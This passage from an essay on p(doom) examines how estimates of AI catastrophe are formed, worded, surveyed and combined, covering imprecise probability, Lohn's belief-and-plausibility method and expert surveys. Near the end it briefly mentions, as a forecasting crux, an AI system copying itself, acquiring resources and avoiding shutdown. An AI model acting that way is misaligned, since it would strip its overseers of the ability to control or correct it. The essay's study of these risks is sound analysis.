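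Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that exaggeration of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable" from track records. They imagine a forecaster who always knows and states the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster got the better score would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

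This is too strong, because the huge numbers depend on the example's setup. The forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison, and only one question in a hundred concerns a risk below 1%. If both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If all of those questions concerned risks below 1%, roughly 1,100 would be enough.

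Larger exaggerations are even easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that, so her forecasts would look doubtful. Existing track records cover mostly everyday questions, so they may well not reveal this fault, but someone could design a test that does. Passing it would show that a forecaster judges rare floods or bank failures well, but we still wouldn't know whether that skill carries over to superintelligence.

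### Deciding without a number

Refusing to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe doesn't remove the need to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. If only the costs matter, the rule is worth having when the chance of the catastrophe is above 1%. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if she thinks such probabilities are meaningless.

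Some decisions require little precision. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that we should take precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. People who can't tell whether the chance is 10% or 50% could still agree that it is above 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not be persuaded, since they think even the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction may be vast overestimates. Knowing that a risk is above some threshold is also less helpful when a government has to decide how much to spend. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A sensible government might respond very differently to the two risks.

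Narayanan and Kapoor have some reason to worry about how officials interpret these probabilities. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than a probability they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist.

They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they can be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse if nobody can forecast it, and whether a policy shouldn't also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. The second question is hard to answer within their argument, because a policy chosen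 to do well at negligible risk may do far too little if the risk is 30%.

They answer critics who ask about underestimates by saying that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. Much of the disagreement is about who bears that burden, which no forecast can settle, however good. They think a government that stops a company from releasing a model owes the company a justification. Someone who fears that the model will kill her may think the company first owes her a justification for releasing it.

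*Not Even Wrong* suggests another way to act without a number. Governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches, choose cheap, reversible measures, and decide in advance which observable harms would lead them to do more. This seems wise, and it makes policy depend less on any one person's guess. But someone still has to divide the budget between AI and pandemics, and that seems hard to do without a rough idea of how likely each danger is.

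### How much evidence lies behind a 0.3

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where one can't. A political scientist who writes the newsletter Hegemon applied this distinction to the probabilities of AI catastrophe that circulated in September 2026, and classed existential threats as uncertainty. He thought percentages create an illusion of precision but are fine if everyone understands them as levels of confidence rather than as lottery odds.

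A percentage leaves out, among other things, what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the "weight" of an argument. Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* defines weight as the quantity of relevant evidence in the argument's premises. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it adds weight either way.

Suppose one person has thrown a drawing pin 1,000 times and seen it land point up 300 times, while another has thrown it ten times and seen it land point up three times. If they go by the observed frequency, both have a credence of 0.3 that it will land point up next time. They then watch ten more throws together, and the pin lands point up every time. The first person has now seen 310 out of 1,010, so her credence rises only to about 0.31. The second has seen 13 out of 20, so his rises to 0.65.

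Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence hardly moves it. Most estimates of p(doom) should have low resilience, because the evidence is thin and much of it is indirect. Christiano has admitted that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, which suggests that his credence can move a long way without new evidence.

A credence can also remain stable for bad reasons. Someone who has held the same p(doom) for twenty years may have thought about it carefully or may just be stubborn. One way to find out is to ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong, and how much seeing it would change their estimate. If they say that five years of highly capable AI systems behaving well would take them from 30% to 5%, we learn much more than we would from the 30% alone.

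If a probability of 0.3 rests on a great deal of evidence, another year of research is unlikely to change it, and the main question is what to do about the danger. If it rests on very little evidence, research could be very valuable, provided there is time to do it, because it might show that the danger is much larger or smaller.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who opens a bag and takes out a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? It is hard to think of a reason to say 0.3 rather than 0.4.

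Theories of imprecise probability let a person avoid choosing a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the most common version, in which a set of probability functions represents someone's beliefs, like a committee in her head whose members each hold a precise opinion. If she knows that a coin is fair, every member says 0.5 for heads. If she knows nothing about the coin, the members' answers may cover everything from 0 to 1. A theory that allows only one number would usually give 0.5 in both cases.

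Many people treat the two kinds of case differently. In a well-known example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. A dislike of unknown odds would explain both choices. Some economists suggest instead that people are wary of bets that someone else might have rigged.

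Precise numbers can also produce a range. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2036 at 0.8, and the chance that nobody has solved alignment by then at 0.5. If she has no idea how the two are related, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. Multiplying them to get 0.4 would assume that they are independent, which is doubtful, since whatever speeds up AI development could also leave less time for alignment.

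Geoffrey Irving's old answer of 10–90% makes more sense under this theory. When he replaced it with 50%, his answer no longer showed that he couldn't narrow the range. For some decisions this doesn't matter, because if a precaution is worthwhile at any risk above 1%, every member of his imaginary committee would vote for it. But the members would disagree about a precaution that is worthwhile only above 40%, and the theory needs a further rule to settle the decision.

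Imprecise probabilities have drawbacks of their own. A committee with members at both 0 and 1 can never narrow its range by ordinary updating, because those two members never change their minds. Elga himself thinks credences should be precise. Suppose someone's credence in a statement ranges from 10% to 90%, and she is offered a bet that loses $10 if the statement is true and wins $15 if it is false. The bet's expected value could be anywhere from -$7.50 to $12.50, so she may reasonably refuse. She is then offered a second bet, which wins $15 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false, and she may refuse that for the same reason. Yet taking both bets would have guaranteed her $5. One reply is that she should consider the two bets together, though Elga thinks her decision about the second shouldn't depend on what she did about the first.

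### Lohn's belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers policymakers a different way to separate likelihood from ignorance. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics, to divide an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. "Belief" is C, the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe. "Plausibility" is 1 − N, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it.

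His example is a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in a star is 1/6, because you have seen one star. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars too. He calculates the probability as p = C/(C+N), which gives 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

The following table applies his method to three experts, with a last column that splits the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

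| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | p = C/(C+N) | p with ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.3, 0.7, 0] | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| [0.003, 0.007, 0.99] | 0.003 | 0.993 | 0.3 | 0.498 |
| [0.3, 0, 0.7] | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

Lohn's formula gives the first two experts the same p(doom) of 0.3. The first claims to know everything relevant and thinks the evidence is mostly against catastrophe, while the second has almost no evidence either way and can rule out almost nothing. A minister would surely want to know which expert was advising her. Lohn also shows that two groups of forecasters whose probabilities differed by a factor of 250 could in theory have had the same Belief in catastrophe.

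The formula gives the third expert a probability of 1 because he has no evidence against a catastrophe, even though his evidence for one is only moderate and he has a lot of ignorance. Splitting his ignorance equally gives 0.65, which seems much more reasonable. The problem gets worse as ignorance grows. An expert with [0.001, 0, 0.999] gets a probability of 1 and an expert with [0, 0.001, 0.999] gets 0, although both have almost no evidence.

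One of Lohn's examples conflicts with the formula. He imagines a witness, 80% reliable, who confidently accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The triplet is [0.8, 0, 0.2], since her unreliability is no evidence of Mustard's innocence. Lohn says the probability of guilt is above 80% and there is no basis for saying how far above, but his formula gives exactly 100%. In a footnote, he describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, which fits the equal split better than it fits the formula.

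These faults affect the conversion into a single probability, not Belief or Plausibility, so it is safer to report those two numbers separately. Lohn mainly wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The answers can make a large difference when an analyst combines opinions. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%, because each adds some evidence for it and neither has any against. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a combined Belief of only about 4%. A journalist who quoted only the "15%" and "20%" would have left out the most important information, which is whether the rest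 of each opinion was ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen.

Lohn also suggests reducing an expert's certainty according to how reliable the analyst thinks the expert is. If the first expert in the table is only 30% reliable, [0.3, 0.7, 0] becomes [0.09, 0.21, 0.7]. Belief falls to 0.09 and Plausibility rises to 0.79, but the formula still gives a probability of 0.3, so a reader who sees only that number can't tell that the analyst discounted the expert.

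He acknowledges that the method has limits. There are several ways to combine experts' triplets, which can give different answers, and some lead to paradoxes. Asking for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable", and policymakers should be as sceptical of the answers as they are of probabilities. The answers might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice at estimating those, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge a witness's reliability than the truth of what she says. Testing this would require enough AI catastrophes to compare the two methods, which he hopes will never happen. He also allows that probability may turn out to be the best tool.

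## How estimates are collected, and how the question changes the answer

When Geoffrey Hinton told *Newsnight* that Evan Hubinger's 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, he was responding to a number someone else had chosen. International Business Times Australia reports that he said yes when the programme asked him to confirm the phrasing. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* then presented the 10% as Hinton's own claim. If he had been given 5% or 20% instead, he might have called that not unreasonable too, and the newspapers would then have printed that number.

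A structured elicitation tries to avoid this. The organisers define the event and the deadline in writing, put the same question to many people, and don't suggest an answer. They also give people longer to think. An interviewee has a few seconds, while the best-known survey of AI researchers takes about a quarter of an hour for all its questions. One participant in a 2022 forecasting tournament recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. More time doesn't guarantee a better answer, and the results still depend a lot on how the organisers word the question and who agrees to answer.

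### The Wave 9 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey, in June 2025. At its launch, the panel had more than 300 experts (including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

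The Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe directly, which at today's population would mean over 800 million deaths within five years. Panelists answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

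| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's risk estimate is five times as high under rapid progress for the two later dates, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

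The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put that risk at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share fell to roughly 30%.

Asking about each scenario separately is better than asking the usual interview question, because it distinguishes opinions about the danger from opinions about the speed of progress.

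Wave 9 also included a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. A journalist could therefore use the same survey to report accurately that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not, or that they think it very unlikely, as long as the report defined the disaster.

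NDTV's article shows how skipping the definition can mislead readers. After giving Hinton's 10%, it says that not all estimates are so alarming and cites a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. The number is the same as Hinton's, but "catastrophic" here means over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would count.

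### Surveys of published AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the third, Grace, Stewart and colleagues looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). In October 2023 they offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so they offered the money to everyone. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

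Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", chosen at random:

| What would cause it | Deadline | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

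The means are much higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high probabilities. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but it would still be 5% if the one worried person had said 6%.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake. For the general question, with no deadline, the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3% and the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

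These answers were about 21 months old when they appeared, so they don't reflect anything that AI systems did in 2025 or 2026. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania points out that the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is roughly right about the size of the risk, but half of these researchers put it at 10% or more, so they don't agree that the danger is negligible.

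Respondents were thinking about permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, as well as human extinction, but newspapers often describe the results as the chance of extinction. In *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods, Katja Grace admits that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She suspects the share may be low, partly because some respondents wrote in other outcomes when they had the chance.

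### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked participants to forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, write down their reasons, and try to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes two groups of participants: superforecasters and experts in subjects related to existential risk.

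The organisers had no practical way to reward people for being right about extinction by 2100, so they tried bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' answers. They also included dozens of shorter-range questions, so that researchers can eventually check whether the people who were right about 2024 or 2030 are also right about later dates.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, about an eightfold gap. In percentage points, the two groups differed more about AI than about any other risk. The larger, hundredfold gap that Narayanan and Kapoor mention is between relatively worried experts and relatively unworried superforecasters.

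Both the technology and the question have changed since 2022. The tournament's 3% was the probability of everyone dying, with no assumption about how fast AI would improve. Wave 9's 10% is the probability of at least a tenth of humanity dying if AI progresses rapidly. The larger number therefore doesn't show that experts have become more worried, and they could even have become less worried.

### Changes in wording

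Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or something similar. People might, for instance, use AI to build a weapon that stays under their control. So the probability of a disaster from loss of control can't be higher than the probability of a disaster from AI in general. Yet in the 2023 survey, the mean answer was 19.4% among respondents asked about loss of control and 16.2% among those asked about AI in general. If the wording had no effect, a gap this large between randomly chosen groups would arise less than 1% of the time. The much smaller 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction.

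Each person saw only one of the questions, so no individual contradicted herself, but the two groups' answers can't both be right. A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture. Psychologists have often found that people judge a specific story to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

The deadline made surprisingly little difference. The mean estimate was 14.4% for the next 100 years and 16.2% for all time. Perhaps most respondents think the danger will come this century or not at all, which would make sense if they expect superintelligence fairly soon. Or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

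For another question in the 2023 survey, respondents divided 100% among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, just over half the 16.2% mean for the general question, although one would expect the assumption that such machines exist to raise the risk. Dividing 100% among all the outcomes may have made people think about the good ones. Both medians were 5%, so the change of format mostly affected the people with high answers.

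The largest wording effect that Grace and colleagues found was in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when they asked about every *occupation* instead. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap remained in the 2024 survey, where the dates were 2042 and 2098.

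A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites the 69-year gap but misstates the first question as asking when machines could do *most* professions as well as a *typical* person. That would be a much easier standard to meet, so an earlier date would be unsurprising. With the actual wording, the gap is very hard to explain, and Grace and colleagues say they can't fully account for it. They suggest some people may have taken the question about occupations to be about when employers would actually replace their workers, although the instructions said otherwise.

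Even asking the same question in reverse changes the answer. Half of the respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. This matters for p(doom) because anyone who thinks the danger begins with such machines has to estimate when they will arrive to say how likely disaster is within a decade.

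Answers also differ when people aren't prompted. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something else.

### Percentages, odds and very small risks

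The most worrying evidence about format comes from an experiment that the Institute ran on the public alongside its tournament. Some college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by almost a factor of a million, which would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

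The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which was responsible. Readers who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed. One thought the format alone would have a large effect, because 0.1% sounds low while one in a thousand sounds high. Another thought the string of tiny examples was more important, and suggested also showing people odds for common events, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails.

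An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought that asking for odds would probably affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a much weaker effect could still change the estimates greatly. If switching to odds lowered the AI experts' 3% estimate by a factor of only 100, the estimate would become 0.03%.

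Grace doubts that the effect undermines her surveys. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels she should enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they had meant something minuscule. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had presumably had more chances to compare AI with other unlikely dangers, yet their numbers were similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher.

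Her first two arguments work well against the idea that people had a tiny number in mind and rounded it up, but less well if people had no number in mind until they saw the question. People asked for a percentage may assume that 5% is a modest answer, just as people shown the lightning example may assume that 1 in a million is. The third argument is better, although some of those respondents may have thought about AI so much because they were worried about it. It is also possible that the percentages are sensible and the odds format distorted people's answers. Because the true risk is unknown, the experiment can show only that at least one format misleads people badly.

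Very small risks are hard to state in any format. A researcher who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 and another who thinks it is one in 10 million may both write 0%. Grace accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. Changing those answers would not affect a median of 5% and would barely affect the mean. The imprecision matters more for estimates like the superforecasters' 0.38% or Wave 9's 0.08%, since little research has tested how well anyone can tell such a risk from one ten times smaller.

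People may also differ in how they turn a feeling into a number. In the tournament, participants who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too. Some of them may think civilisation is fragile. But "quite unlikely" might also mean 10% to one person and 0.1% to another, in which case part of their disagreement about AI comes from how they use the scale.

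Most people choose round numbers, so a few changed answers can make the median jump. Suppose 51 of 101 researchers say 5% and 50 say 10%. The median is 5%. If one person moves from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. Something like this probably happened between the last two AI Impacts surveys. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, and in December 2024 the share for all three wordings together was 51%. The median for the general question doubled, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but it would have been misleading to report that they now thought the risk was twice as high.

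### Who chooses to answer

In 2023, 85% of the researchers who received an invitation to AI Impacts' survey didn't respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is.

Grace has several good reasons to think that this didn't happen on a large scale. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many can have come from the AI safety community. Among respondents who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little", the median risk was still 5%.

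She also compared groups that responded at different rates. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave a higher median risk, so including more of them would have made the results more pessimistic.

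None of this tells us directly what the other 85% think, and their answers could change the medians. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. At least about 49% of non-respondents would have to do the same for the median of everyone invited to be 5% or more. That would still be the case if non-respondents were a little less worried than respondents, but not if they were ten percentage points less likely to give such an answer. The newer median of 10% is more sensitive, because only 51% of respondents gave that much or more. The median of everyone invited would be lower if non-respondents were even slightly less likely to do so.

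About 1,560 researchers who had recently published at leading venues put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher. Whatever the non-respondents think, this shows that more than a few cranks worry about such outcomes.

The choice of whom to invite also affects the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since they chose it as a career. That optimism could make them expect powerful AI too soon, but it wouldn't necessarily make them overestimate the danger. The AI Impacts team thinks its December 2024 survey has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, where most of the people whose p(doom) makes headlines work. Those companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which the survey took its names.

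The tournament had a different problem, because it needed people willing to spend many hours debating catastrophic risks with strangers. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so part of the gap between the groups may come from their social circles rather than expertise. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who signed up were unusually open to strange ideas, which is plausible, but no one measured their personalities.

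The audience at a public event at Harvard is an extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports their answers to almost the same question that AI Impacts had put to researchers in 2023. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, against 5% and 16.2% for the researchers. People who attend an event on existential risk from AI are surely more worried about it than most. Some of the difference may also arise because the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and because AI had advanced in the meantime.

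### Predicting what other people will say

Organisers can misreport the results of even a carefully designed survey. The panel's first results, in 2025, included the claim that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the Institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panelists would say, in December 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was.

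The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose a panelist is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. She should answer 25%, although she thinks there is no chance of rapid progress. Another panelist might give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect everyone to recognise it if it comes. He expects a vote of either 0% or 100%, so he might also answer 25%, the average weighted by probability. Readers on an online forum spotted the mistake, and the Institute corrected its report to say that 23% was a predicted share of the panel.

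Bringing in the panelists' opinions made sense, because nobody can measure objectively whether progress has been "rapid", but anyone can count votes. Wave 8, in April and May 2026, used those opinions better. Its question, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. It was defined as an AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 80%, and this figure is a probability because a majority either will or will not agree by then.

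The earlier mistake of treating predicted votes as probabilities also undermines attempts to get a single risk of catastrophe from Wave 9. Suppose we weight rapid progress at 23%, slow progress at 28% and something in between at 49%, and guess that the in-between risk by 2100 is 5%. The total is 0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 5%, or about 5.3%, but it has no clear meaning because the weights are predicted votes. We can safely conclude only that someone who accepts the median expert's two figures for 2100, and thinks moderate progress would be neither safer than slow progress nor more dangerous than rapid, should put the overall risk between 2% and 10%.

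### Where an interview figure of 0.3 would fall

Suppose an executive tells an interviewer that his p(doom) is 30% and says no more. The table compares this figure with the medians from the surveys and the tournament.

| Who answered | Event and deadline | Median | 30% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Wave 9 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, given rapid progress | 10% | 3 times as high |
| Experts, Wave 9 | The same, given slow progress | 2% | 15 times as high |
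| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 3 times as high |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 6 times as high |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 10 times as high |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 79 times as high |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% | Lower |

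If he means that AI will kill everyone by 2036, he disagrees with the Wave 9 experts more than the table suggests. He must also give at least a 30% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by then. The median expert gives that outcome a 5% chance by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. His estimate would be at least six times as high, for a deadline 14 years earlier.

He may instead mean that humans will permanently lose control of their future, perhaps without many deaths. Wave 9 doesn't cover that outcome, and the AI Impacts question is the closest match. His 30% would be well above the median of 10%, but about a quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more, so it wouldn't be eccentric.

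An executive who told an interviewer in 2026 that there was a 30% chance of disaster within a decade may mean only that something will go badly wrong. The median Wave 9 expert gave a 62% chance of an AI incident that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and, if one happens, a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the two gives a 31% chance of such an incident by 2035, so the executive would be saying roughly what the typical expert on the panel already believed.

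## Comparing and combining estimates that disagree

People who state different probabilities of doom are often answering different questions, but even people who answer the same question can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 such people work together for eight weeks to find out why.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

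In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and then agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one for which the Institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI.

In the Institute's 2022 tournament, the sceptics had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to say more than 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Since the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided AI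 researchers are in general.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrow, covering only extinction and a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left a billion people alive in a growing economy would not count.

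The sceptics began by reading essays on the case for worry. Participants then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
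|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Sources that report 25% against 0.1% use the medians from the start of the project, and those that report 20% against 0.12% use the medians from the end.

Little of this movement came from persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

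Such stubbornness is fairly common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

The medians don't show how much the members of each group disagreed with one another. The most worried sceptic ended at 2%, which was close to the 2.4% of the least worried member of the other group but 20,000 times the estimate of the least worried sceptic.

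### What the two groups disagreed about

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

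The sceptics said real demonstrations of this sort would persuade them much more than theoretical arguments would. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't by itself show that a system can copy itself or resist shutdown.

Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outdo human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

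Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population, and very low human wellbeing. At a constant annual hazard, 30% over a thousand years comes to about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the sceptics' 0.12%. The sceptics must therefore have expected most of the danger to come later, or to come from outcomes that the narrower definition left out. The narrower definition can't fully explain the gap, though, because the groups still differed greatly on the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

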